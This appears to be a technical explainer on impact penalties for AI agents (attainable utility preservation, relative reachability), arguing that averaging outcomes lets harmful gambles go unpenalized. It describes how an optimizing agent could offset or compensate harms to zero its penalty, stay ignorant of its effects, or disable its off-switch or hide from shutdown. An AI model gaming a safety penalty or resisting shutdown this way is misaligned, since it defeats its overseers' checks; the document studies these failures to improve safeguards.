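# Why impact measures that compare expected values miss changes in the distribution of outcomes

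## What an impact penalty compares

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI agent's action changes the world. Designers use it as an impact penalty by subtracting it from the agent's task reward, which gives the agent a reason to finish its task without changing more than the task needs. Every impact penalty compares what follows the agent's action with a baseline, which is what would have happened without that action, usually if the agent had done nothing. The best-known penalties compare how well the agent could expect to do at various goals, on average, after acting and after doing nothing. Very different distributions of outcomes can have the same average, so an action can greatly change the range of possible outcomes without incurring a penalty.

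### Side effects

The standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment effectively gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

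The same worry now applies to software. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists modifying data and triggering irreversible side effects among the harms that agents can cause through external tools, and gives an unintended DELETE statement as an example.

Amodei and colleagues suggest penalizing "change to the environment" in general, instead of listing every object the robot should not break. Most tasks require some change, so banning it entirely would be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. The robot can avoid the vase by taking slightly longer to cross the room, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible. A penalty of the right size outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase,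 but not the large gain from making the omelette. To define "change", researchers use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions bring reward.

### States, policies and Q-values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists its parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

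A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their weighted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.996, a reward a hundred steps away counts about two thirds as much as an immediate one.

Chance enters at every step, so the same policy can give different returns on different runs. The value of a state is the expected return from there, "expected" in the sense of probability theory: the average over everything that could happen, each possibility weighted by its probability. The optimal value V(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. The optimal Q-value, Q(s, a), fixes the first move. It is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as well as possible:

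Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. Because of this averaging, a Q-value is a single number even when many next states are possible.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the observation that a high-impact action changes how well the agent could do at many different goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every objective that involves vases. Damage to a factory machine impedes every objective that needs the machine. So they measure impact through a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that serve only to measure impact and play no part in setting the task. For each auxiliary goal the agent has an attainable utility: the expected total reward it could get if it pursued that goal as well as possible from now on. This is exactly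 an optimal Q-value. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, adds up how far an action moves these numbers from where doing nothing would leave them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals, and "no-op" is the action of doing nothing. The agent has to estimate how well it would do at each goal if it tried, but it never has to pursue any of them.

The raw penalty depends on arbitrary units, since multiplying an auxiliary reward by ten multiplies its Q-values by ten and leaves the goal itself unchanged. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a scale. When all auxiliary rewards are positive, the scale can be the total attainable utility after doing nothing, Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op); another option is the penalty of some mild reference action. The agent then maximizes

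R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ, a number of at least zero, sets how heavily impact weighs. Loosely, λ expresses how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be.

Some invented numbers illustrate the formula for the vase example. The auxiliary goals are keeping flowers fresh in the vase, keeping the floor dry and standing by the window. The robot's attainable utilities for these goals are 10, 6 and 8 after doing nothing. They are 0, 1 and 9 after the short cut, which breaks the vase, wets the floor and happens to leave the robot nearer the window. The absolute differences add up to 16 and the scale is 24, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty for the short cut is about 0.45. A detour that changes only the last utility, from 8 to 7, has a penalty of about 0.03. If delivering the box is worth 1 by the short cut and 0.9 by the slower detour,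 the totals after the penalty are 0.55 for the short cut and 0.87 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

This example uses goals that mention the vase, which seems to require knowing in advance that the vase matters. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues instead drew the auxiliary goals at random, 30 by default, with λ at 0.67. They expected attainable utilities for different goals to tend to move together, so that an agent that keeps its options open for arbitrary goals also keeps them open for the goal its designer should have specified.

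In their test worlds, the weight λ has a practical upper limit of 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can attain nothing for any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the whole scale, so the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

### Relative reachability and the general form

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a related measure built on which states the agent can still get to. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

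R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and the maximum is over policies. A state that the agent can reach at once scores 1, a distant one scores less, and an unreachable one scores 0.

The simplest penalty on this footing would be one minus the reachability of the baseline state. It has a bad flaw: any irreversible act brings it to its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability repairs this by looking at all states. For each state, take the drop in reachability between the baseline and the current state, count it as zero if reachability rose, and average over the states:

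d(current; baseline) = (1/n) Σₓ max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0)

where n is the number of states. A hundred broken vases put far more states out of reach than one does.

Krakovna and colleagues then point out that their measure and AUP are instances of one form, the value-difference measure:

d(current; baseline) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current))

x ranges over sources of value, Vₓ is how much of that value the agent can expect to get, wₓ is a weight, and f turns a difference in Vₓ into a penalty. In relative reachability, the sources are states and f counts only losses (the truncated difference). In AUP, the sources are auxiliary goals and f is the absolute value.

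Reachability is an expected value, as attainable utility is, though it may sound more like a plain fact about where the agent can go. If γ = 1/2, a state that the agent is certain to reach in two steps has a reachability of 1/4, and so does a state that the agent has a 1/2 chance of reaching in one step and otherwise never reaches.

### The baseline

An impact penalty that uses the obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent began, also penalizes changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry human, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

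The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now had the agent done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in that world as well, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But this baseline causes problems when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Without the agent the vase would break, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent therefore does best to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back, which is called offsetting.

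Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. The baseline is a world in which the agent has done everything it did up to now and skips only the present action, represented by the no-op in the AUP formula. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an earlier post on AUP, gives the example of a plan to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. The penalty for walking is based on comparing opening the door and walking with opening the door and waiting. Each action is penalized once, when the agent takes it, so an agent that rescues a vase has nothing to offset later.

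A comparison over one step can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once gives an attainable utility of 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal would disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. An inaction rollout fixes this by using a model to simulate several steps of doing nothing after both the action and the baseline, then comparing the results at the end.

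Even so, none of these baselines is right in every situation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that if an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, it will probably crash. Inaction is therefore a poor standard of harmlessness in this case. Krakovna and colleagues observe that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Some offsetting is also desirable. An agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops should close it again before the wind knocks something over, but the stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent when it opens the door and gives it no credit for closing it. The designer of a penalty has to resolve these problems before considering averages, and a better way of comparing distributions will not resolve them.

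### Why gains count as well as losses

Because AUP uses an absolute value, it penalizes an agent for becoming more able to achieve a goal, just as it does for becoming less able. The penalty on gains discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead the agent's designers to switch it off, its attainable utilities on the baseline side are close to zero, since an agent that is off achieves nothing. Hiding from the designers raises them all. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize hiding, while under AUP hiding is among the most heavily penalized actions. *Towards a New Impact Measure* makes the broader point that impact includes both using resources on one goal, which takes them away from others, and gathering resources or power, which makes nearly every goal easier.

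Krakovna and colleagues concede that penalizing all differences can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalizing only decreases does. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a plant controller that finds a way to sequester carbon dioxide at no cost, but is discouraged from using it by an impact penalty.

### Outcomes and their averages

Every quantity in the comparison so far has been an expected value, which can differ from the outcome. The outcome is the total reward for an auxiliary goal, counted after the action and everything that follows it. Until then the outcome is random, and the outcome distribution gives the probability of each outcome that might follow the action. Attainable utility is the mean of that distribution when the agent pursues the goal as well as it can.

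Reinforcement learning mostly uses the mean return. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that the distribution of the random return matters in its own right, and some researchers now train agents to predict it. Researchers have also considered using distributions in impact penalties. Amodei and colleagues briefly mentioned the possibility of comparing distributions over future states, and in 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein argued for measuring impact with probabilities. When Lindner and colleagues took up that argument in 2021, they knew of no concrete method that had implemented it.

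A small example makes the difference plain. A robot has to carry a crate across a greenhouse in which 100 seedlings are growing. There is one auxiliary goal, which pays one point for each seedling alive at the end of the week, without discounting. If the robot does nothing now and then tends the seedlings as well as it can, 40, 50 or 60 of them survive, depending on the weather. It has several ways to get the crate across, and each does something to the greenhouse:

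- Option A turns an unlabelled heating valve that sticks out into the path. Half the time this brings full heat and every seedling lives; half the time it cuts the heat and every seedling dies.
- Option B shuts the roof vents and leaves the climate to an automatic controller. The weather stops mattering and 50 seedlings survive, except that one time in a hundred the controller fails and kills them all, and one time in a hundred it hits on ideal settings and saves them all.
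- Option C goes through a side door and lets in the cold. Only 40 seedlings survive, unless the draught sets off a backup heater, which happens one time in six and saves all 100.
- Option D takes down a dusty shade cloth, and thirty more seedlings survive whatever the weather.

In each case the robot then tends the seedlings as well as it can, so the means in the table are attainable utilities.

| | Seedlings alive | Probabilities | Mean |
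|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 40, 50, 60 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 50 |
| Option A | 0, 100 | 1/2, 1/2 | 50 |
| Option B | 0, 50, 100 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 50 |
| Option C | 40, 100 | 5/6, 1/6 | 50 |
| Option D | 70, 80, 90 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 80 |

The cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability that the outcome is x or less, describes what the last column leaves out. For doing nothing, F(x) is 0 below 40 and jumps to 1/4 at 40, 3/4 at 50 and 1 at 60. For option A, it is 1/2 from 0 until it jumps to 1 at 100.

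The same function F also gives the quantiles. The 10% quantile is the smallest outcome at which F reaches at least 0.1, which is 40 seedlings after doing nothing and 0 after option A. A quantile may not be unique where F is flat. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition under which any number from 0 to 100 is a median of option A, and taking the smallest is a convention.

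Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the agent does nothing, the outcome is 10 away from the mean half the time and equal to it otherwise, so the variance is 50. Under option A, the outcome is always 50 away from the mean, so the variance is 2,500.

Under AUP, options A, B and C each have a penalty of |50 − 50| = 0, because the attainable utility is 50 after each of them and 50 after doing nothing. The sum is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 100 for option A, 0.98 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 for option B, and 5/6 × 40 + 1/6 × 100 for option C. Each option makes a mean-preserving change, which alters the distribution of outcomes but not its average. Option D has a penalty of 30, which is divided by the scale of 50 and multiplied by λ = 0.67, reducing the task reward by about 0.40. If getting the crate across is worth 1, the robot nets 0.60 with option D, which saves thirty extra seedlings in any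 weather, and a full 1 with option A, which kills all the seedlings half the time.

If the source of value is the number of seedlings, Vₓ is the same before and after for options A, B and C. The penalty is therefore zero under any value-difference measure f that gives zero when there is no difference, so the choice of measure doesn't matter much. Changing the scale or the weight doesn't help either, because they only multiply that zero. The truncated difference also gives zero for option D.

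AUP misses changes in the distribution of outcomes because it averages over the possible outcomes for the action and for the baseline before subtracting one from the other. The absolute value prevents gains on one auxiliary goal from cancelling losses on another, but good and bad outcomes for the same goal have already cancelled inside each Q-value. In their review, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) make the related point that even in a random environment, the baseline side of AUP is not random, because its entries are optimal Q-values. Recent work still compares single numbers. For example, the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which is meant for language-model agents among others, sums the absolute differences between scalar scores for an action and a baseline action.

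## How an average-based penalty is brought to zero

Options A, B and C have no penalty under AUP because good and bad outcomes for the same goal cancel before the formula takes the absolute value.

These three options happen to balance exactly. An agent can also take an action that has a penalty and bring that penalty to zero by adding something good to the action.

### Compensated harm

Suppose the quickest way across the greenhouse is to haul the crate over an old heating pipe. One time in ten, the pipe cracks and all 50 seedlings die. Otherwise the week goes exactly as it would have if the robot had done nothing. The average number of survivors is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45, and the penalty is |45 − 50| = 5.

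Now suppose a van carrying a grow lamp is about to leave, and the robot can take the lamp on its way past. If the pipe holds, the lamp saves about 5.6 more seedlings on average. The mean is then 0.9 × 55.6 ≈ 50, so the penalty is 0, even though there is still a 10% chance that all the seedlings die.

If a harm has probability p and causes a loss of L, the other outcomes have to rise by pL/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged. A smaller rise is enough to hide a rarer harm of the same size. For the pipe, the required rise is 0.1 × 50/0.9, or about 5.6 seedlings. For a 1% chance of the same loss, it is about half a seedling.

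This may not count as a failure. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models an agent that starts with an imperfect objective and learns the true one later. It shows that the policy with the highest average return trades the imperfect reward off against the agent's ability to achieve a range of future tasks. Because policies are compared by their averages, a sure 50 living seedlings and a coin flip between 0 and 100 are equally good preparation if the true objective turns out to be the number of living seedlings.

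That defence depends on the later objective being proportional to the number of seedlings. A customer who needs forty of them will certainly get them if the robot does nothing, but only half the time under option A. A designer who thought of this customer could add "at least forty alive" as another auxiliary goal, but impact penalties are used because nobody can list everything that might matter.

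### When compensation pays

With the scale of 50 and λ = 0.67, a penalty of 5 takes about 0.067 off the task reward. Suppose the pipe route is worth 1 and a safe route is worth 0.95. Without the lamp, the pipe route scores 0.933, so the robot chooses the safe route. If stopping for the lamp removes the penalty but lowers the task reward by 0.02, the pipe route scores 0.98 and the robot chooses it. An optimizer therefore has reason to compensate when doing so lowers the task reward by less than the penalty it removes and the compensated action then scores higher than every harmless one.

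The robot never gains from the harm itself. The penalty can't fall below zero, and doing nothing already has a penalty of zero, so the robot has no reason to take a gamble that doesn't help with the task. If the safe route were worth 0.99, the robot would take it with or without the lamp. But if a safe route and a compensated harmful one were worth the same, the penalty would not make the robot prefer the safe one.

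An optimizer compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest reward minus penalty. Among the harmful plans, those whose good and bad outcomes happen to balance will score higher than the rest, so the agent can choose one without intending to hide anything.

AUP does make compensation harder than the arithmetic suggests. Attainable utility after doing nothing counts everything the agent could still do for the goal from the next step on. If the van stayed all week, a robot devoted to the seedlings could do nothing now and fetch the lamp later. The baseline would then average 55.6 as well, and the pipe route with the lamp would have a penalty of 5.6. Only an opportunity that is about to pass can offset a harm. (The greenhouse example assumes this for option D too: the robot takes the shade cloth down now or never.)

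The penalty also depends on whether the harm and the compensation are one action or two. Suppose the van leaves one step later, and the robot first hauls the crate and then takes the lamp. Hauling adds 5.6 to the penalty, because it lowers what a devoted robot could still reach from 55.6 to 50. Taking the lamp adds another 5, because letting the van go would leave the average at 45. The total is 10.6, about twice the penalty for the harm alone. But what counts as one action depends on how the designer sets up the problem. For example, an agent that acts by running scripts can put both the harm and the compensation into one script.

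Tuning λ doesn't help when an action's penalty is exactly zero, because λ only multiplies the penalty. Overman and Bayati raise λ automatically each time they observe a loss and lower it after safe actions. This works on actions with a nonzero penalty, but if an action has zero penalty and a higher task score than the baseline action, the agent prefers it at every λ.

### Resolved gambles and the stepwise baseline

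With a stepwise baseline, the robot is never penalized for the seedlings' death. In option A, the penalty for turning the valve is |50 − 50| = 0. Suppose turning the valve cuts the heat and the seedlings die. The dead seedlings are then part of the baseline, and the attainable utility is 0 whatever the robot does, so the penalty for its next action and every action after that is |0 − 0| = 0.

Leaving out discounting and any reward along the way, the gap between the state the agent lands in, s₁, and what it could have expected after doing nothing has two parts:

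V(s₁) − Q(s₀, no-op) = [Q(s₀, a) − Q(s₀, no-op)] + [V(s₁) − Q(s₀, a)]

AUP penalizes only the first bracket. The second bracket is luck, the difference between the actual result and the average, and it is never part of the penalty. For option A, the first bracket is 0 and the second is either −50 or +50.

The penalty of Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, applies to the state the agent has actually reached. If turning the valve settles everything at once, that state is worth either 0 or 100, and the penalty is 50 either way. If the seedlings' fate depends on something later in the week, the state is still worth 50 on average when it is measured, so the penalty is zero. The zero for option A in the previous section comes from this second case. A penalty on the states reached can therefore detect gambles that resolve within a step but misses slower ones. Inaction rollouts, which simulate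 several steps of doing nothing, let it detect some slower gambles too, but only if the designer compares the simulated runs one by one. Averaging over the runs first gives a value of 50 again, and so a penalty of zero.

The same weakness appears even when nothing is random. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. By the time the vase reaches the ground, a broken vase is the default outcome, so a plain stepwise baseline never penalizes the drop. Adding rollouts penalizes it, but an agent that has opened the front door still has no reason to close it, because the damage from the wind has by then become the default outcome.

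For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode. This also deals with resolved gambles. If the robot had never acted, 50 seedlings would live on average. After option A, either 0 or 100 live, so the robot receives a penalty of 50 at every step from then on. A robot that plans ahead will take those penalties into account before it touches the valve. Its expected penalty is now higher, even though the expected number of seedlings is the same, because the absolute value is taken separately in each branch of the gamble.

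The drawback is offsetting. If the heat comes on and all 100 seedlings live, the robot is penalized 50 per step for the surplus, and it can bring the penalty to zero by killing 50 of them. Krakovna and colleagues observed offsetting when they ran the task with the vase on the conveyor belt. With the fixed inaction baseline, every absolute-value penalty made the agent put the vase back on the belt, but none did with the stepwise baseline.

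The future-tasks paper proposes changing the task reward. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is intact, and not just for lifting it off, it loses reward by putting the vase back. This works for effects that are part of the task. The seedlings aren't part of the task of moving a crate, so nothing in the task reward would protect the lucky fifty.

### Averaging before or after the absolute value

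With the fixed baseline, the agent incurs a separate penalty for each way the gamble can turn out. This means taking the absolute value before averaging instead of after. Let X be the outcome after the action and Y the outcome after doing nothing. For each goal, AUP computes |E[X] − E[Y]|, the absolute difference between the averages. The fixed baseline gives E|X − Y|, the average of the absolute differences. This is never smaller than the AUP term, and the two differ whenever X − Y changes sign, meaning that the action helps in some cases and hurts in others.

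Naiff and Goel set out both orders in their review. In one scheme, which goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, a designer picks a very large number of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or a closing price on the Shanghai stock exchange. An agent with low impact should leave them about where they would have been. Naiff and Goel collect the features of a state s into a vector Φ(s), treat the vector for the baseline state as random, and suggest as one possible measure

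D = E[ maxᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(baseline)| ]

where φᵢ is the i-th feature. With a single feature, this is E|X − Y|. In another proposal they review, the measure is the largest value of |E[u | action] − E[u | no-op]| over a set of utility functions u and background facts. That version averages first, so for any one u it misses the same things as AUP.

A theorem in Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, makes clear what each order measures. They define the harm of an action as how much worse off someone is than they would have been under a default action, counting cases where the person is better off as zero. The benefit is the reverse. In any single case, the difference X − Y is benefit minus harm, so on average

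E[X] − E[Y] = expected benefit − expected harm

In the same notation, E|X − Y| is expected benefit plus expected harm. For the pipe route with the lamp, expected benefit and expected harm are both 5, so the average-based penalty is |5 − 5| = 0, while E|X − Y| is 5 + 5 = 10.

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent to any amount of harm that comes with an equal amount of benefit. Their work with drug doses illustrates how much harm we can miss by looking only at an average. They used a model fitted to trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole to find the dose with the greatest average improvement in symptoms. A lower dose would have reduced the expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%.

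### What doing nothing costs

E|X − Y| seems like the obvious replacement, but it isn't fully defined until the designer chooses how X and Y are jointly distributed, which Naiff and Goel's formula doesn't specify. The simplest choice is to draw the two independently, by simulating one week with the action and another week without it.

This penalizes the robot even when it does nothing. In that case, X and Y are independent draws from 40, 50 and 60, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. They differ by 20 with probability 1/8 and by 10 with probability 1/2. The average difference is therefore 20 × 1/8 + 10 × 1/2 = 7.5, and the weather causes all of it.

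This addition to the penalty does harm because it varies between actions, whereas a constant would not affect the agent's choices. Under option B the outcome is almost always 50, which is at most 10 away from anything the weather can produce, so the penalty is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 50 = 5.9. An agent with this penalty would therefore rather hand the greenhouse to a controller that kills everything one time in a hundred than leave it alone. With independent draws, an action that fixes the outcome at the median of the baseline has the lowest penalty. This gives the agent a reason to remove randomness even when its task doesn't call for it.

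The method in the future-tasks paper has the same problem. It gives the agent an auxiliary reward for being able to reach possible future goals. The agent earns the reward for a goal only once both it and an imaginary reference agent, which starts from the baseline state, have reached that goal. If they take N and N′ steps, with N and N′ independent, the reward for the goal is E[γ^max(N, N′)].

With γ = 1/2, two cases from the previous section have a reachability of 1/4: certain arrival in two steps, and a 1/2 chance of arriving in one step and otherwise never. If the baseline is the certain case and the agent's action turns it into the gamble, its reward drops from 1/4 to 1/8, so this method does detect the change. But if the baseline is itself the gamble, an agent that does nothing also gets only 1/8, because both it and the reference agent have to arrive. It could get the full 1/4 by making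 sure it arrives in one step. Krakovna and colleagues prove that doing nothing maximizes the auxiliary reward, but only for deterministic environments.

### Sharing the randomness

One repair is to compare the agent's world with the baseline under the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates all its chance events. The future-tasks paper suggests this in an appendix on random environments. In its example, the agent stands still in a room while, 10% of the time, a human walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere with the human in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90%. The paper suggests using the same seed because an average over the two possibilities can't express both requirements.

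In the greenhouse, this means comparing the two worlds under the same weather. The penalty for doing nothing is then 0, because X and Y are always equal. The penalty is 30 for option D and 10 for the compensated pipe route.

Shared randomness also makes small effects visible. Richens and colleagues describe an investor whose return is normally distributed, with a mean and a standard deviation of $100, and an assistant that can add $10 for certain. With independent draws, the penalty is about $112.8 for leaving the investment alone and about $113.1 for adding the $10, so the effect of the action is almost lost in market noise. With shared draws, the penalties are $0 and $10.

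Nobody can observe both worlds. Krakovna and colleagues say it's unclear how to implement their suggestion outside simulated environments. Even in a simulator, the same random number has to drive the same event in both runs, and one extra draw in either run can change which random number each later event gets.

Outcome statistics alone can't supply the missing information. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so the two outcome distributions are identical. But the second treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10% of all those treated, while the first kills nobody. Compared with no treatment, the average difference per patient is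 0.3 for the first treatment and 0.5 for the second. Calculating these differences requires a causal model of what would have happened to each patient without treatment.

Naiff and Goel note that in a chaotic world, lifting a finger can affect the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. If every action reshuffles the week's weather in this way, every action gets a penalty of up to 7.5 even with a shared seed, while doing nothing gets a penalty of 0, so the agent would have a reason never to act. Comparing averages avoids this problem because the reshuffling doesn't change the average. Naiff and Goel want a measure to respond only to effects that the agent can predict, and ignoring this kind of noise is an advantage of the average-based penalty.

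### Subtracting each distribution's own spread

The other repair keeps the independent draws and subtracts the part of the difference that comes from randomness within each distribution:

2·E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from the same distributions as X and Y. Statisticians call this the energy distance. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, so doing nothing again incurs no penalty, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the joint distribution of X and Y.

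For option A, E|X − Y| is 50, two draws from option A differ by 50 on average, and two draws from the baseline differ by 7.5 on average. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 50 − 50 − 7.5 = 42.5. The table compares all the versions. In its shared-weather column, the valve, the controller, the backup heater and the pipe behave the same way in any weather.

| | Difference of averages | Average difference, independent draws | Average difference, shared weather | Energy distance |
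|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Option A | 0 | 50 | 50 | 42.5 |
| Option B | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Option C | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Option D | 30 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Pipe route with lamp | 0 | 13.6 | 10 | 3.7 |

The energy distance is above zero for every harmful option, but added risk can lower it. If option B's controller never failed and exactly 50 seedlings always survived, the energy distance would be 2.5. Adding a 1% chance of losing every seedling and an equal chance of saving every seedling lowers it to 2.3.

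The energy distance equals twice the area under the squared gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. A gap of 0.01 counts as 0.0001 after squaring, so the rare disaster adds almost nothing. The extra spread also brings option B slightly closer to the baseline, which is itself spread out. A designer who worries mainly about rare catastrophes shouldn't rely on this measure, even though it detects every change in the distribution.

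### Certainty and ignorance

This problem does not arise in a deterministic world if the agent knows exactly how that world works. Each action then has a single outcome, so X and Y are plain numbers, and |E[X] − E[Y]| and E|X − Y| both equal |X − Y|. If the pipe cracks, the penalty is 50, and no lamp can reduce it because there is no good branch in which to add the lamp's benefit.

Some of the evidence for these penalties comes from experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, who estimated reachability with a method that assumes a deterministic environment. Good results in those experiments don't show that a penalty can handle gambles.

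Outside toy worlds, the agent's ignorance has the same effect as chance. Naiff and Goel stress that even if the universe is deterministic, no agent has access to its true laws, so an agent has to compute its impact from an imperfect model. In option A, for example, the plumbing already determines whether turning the valve brings heat or cuts it off, but the robot doesn't know which. It gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, so it calculates an average of 50 and a penalty of 0.

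Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds this averaging into the definition. His version of AUP is for agents that can't observe the whole state of the world and have to rely on beliefs about it. For k auxiliary utilities uᵢ, the penalty is

(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

where b is the agent's belief about the state before the action and b′ its belief afterwards. A separate term of the same form protects the off-switch, using a utility that is 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't.

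Suppose the agent believes a switch has a 50% chance of working, and then swaps two wires, which breaks the switch if it was working and fixes it if it was broken. The expected value is 1/2 both before and after the swap, so this term is zero, even though the agent can be certain that it has changed the switch.

A penalty based on the agent's beliefs also gives it a reason to stay ignorant. If the robot traced the pipes and found that the valve cuts off the heat, the penalty for turning it would be 50, but the penalty is zero if the robot never checks. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent might tamper with its own world model to "believe" that its impact is low. The greenhouse robot can get the same result more easily by leaving the pipes unchecked.

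## How far more auxiliary goals repair the penalty

The greenhouse robot has had only one auxiliary goal so far, the number of living seedlings. AUP normally uses many, and enough expected values determine the whole distribution. For example, if a goal gives a reward of 1 when exactly 40 seedlings survive and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability that exactly 40 survive. With one such goal for every possible number of survivors, any change in the outcome distribution would change at least one expected value, so the AUP penalty would be above zero even though it still compares only averages.

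Whether adding auxiliary goals fixes AUP in practice depends on how many are needed and on what an optimizer can do when the designer uses fewer.

### Counting the free directions

Suppose the outcome can take n values x₁, …, xₙ, and an action changes the probability of xⱼ by δⱼ. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the action, so the changes δⱼ add up to 0. The action changes the expected value of an auxiliary goal u by

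δ₁u(x₁) + δ₂u(x₂) + … + δₙu(xₙ)

AUP adds absolute values, so the penalty is zero only if this sum is zero for every goal. N goals therefore give N linear equations, and keeping the total probability at 1 gives one more. With n unknowns, the distribution can still change in at least n − 1 − N independent directions without a penalty. For 1,001 possible outcomes and AUP's default of 30 goals, that is at least 970 directions. The number is higher if some goals are combinations of others, because those goals add no new equations.

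The smallest interesting case has three outcomes, 0, 50 and 100, and one goal that pays a point per seedling. One direction is then free. It adds t to the probability of 0, takes 2t from the probability of 50 and adds t to the probability of 100. The expected number of seedlings changes by 0 × t − 50 × 2t + 100 × t = 0. For any other goal u, the expected value changes by

t × [u(0) − 2u(50) + u(100)]

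The bracket is zero only if u(50) lies halfway between u(0) and u(100). If a goal is a curved function of the outcome, such as 10 times its square root, its expected value changes. For the square-root goal, the bracket is 0 − 141.4 + 100 = −41.4, so a t of 0.01 lowers the expected value by about 0.41. The expected values of the linear goal and this curved one together determine any distribution over these three outcomes.

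The same count applies to the states an action can lead to. The expected value of an auxiliary goal after the action is a weighted sum of the goal's values in the possible next states, so each goal again gives one linear equation.

### Curved goals in the greenhouse

Under the square-root goal, each extra seedling is worth less than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value resources in this way, but here the curve serves only to measure impact. Assuming that the same care for the seedlings is best for both goals, their attainable utilities are:

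| | Linear goal | Square-root goal |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 50 | 70.5 |
| Option A | 50 | 50.0 |
| Option B | 50 | 70.3 |
| Option C | 50 | 69.4 |
| Option D | 80 | 89.4 |

Options A, B and C now all have a penalty, but it is not always large enough to deter the robot. The scale is 120.5, so with λ = 0.67 option A loses 0.11 of its task reward, option C loses 0.006 and option B loses 0.001. Option D loses 0.27, even though it is beneficial. If a harmless route were worth 0.95, the robot would take it instead of turning the valve, but it would still prefer option B to the harmless route.

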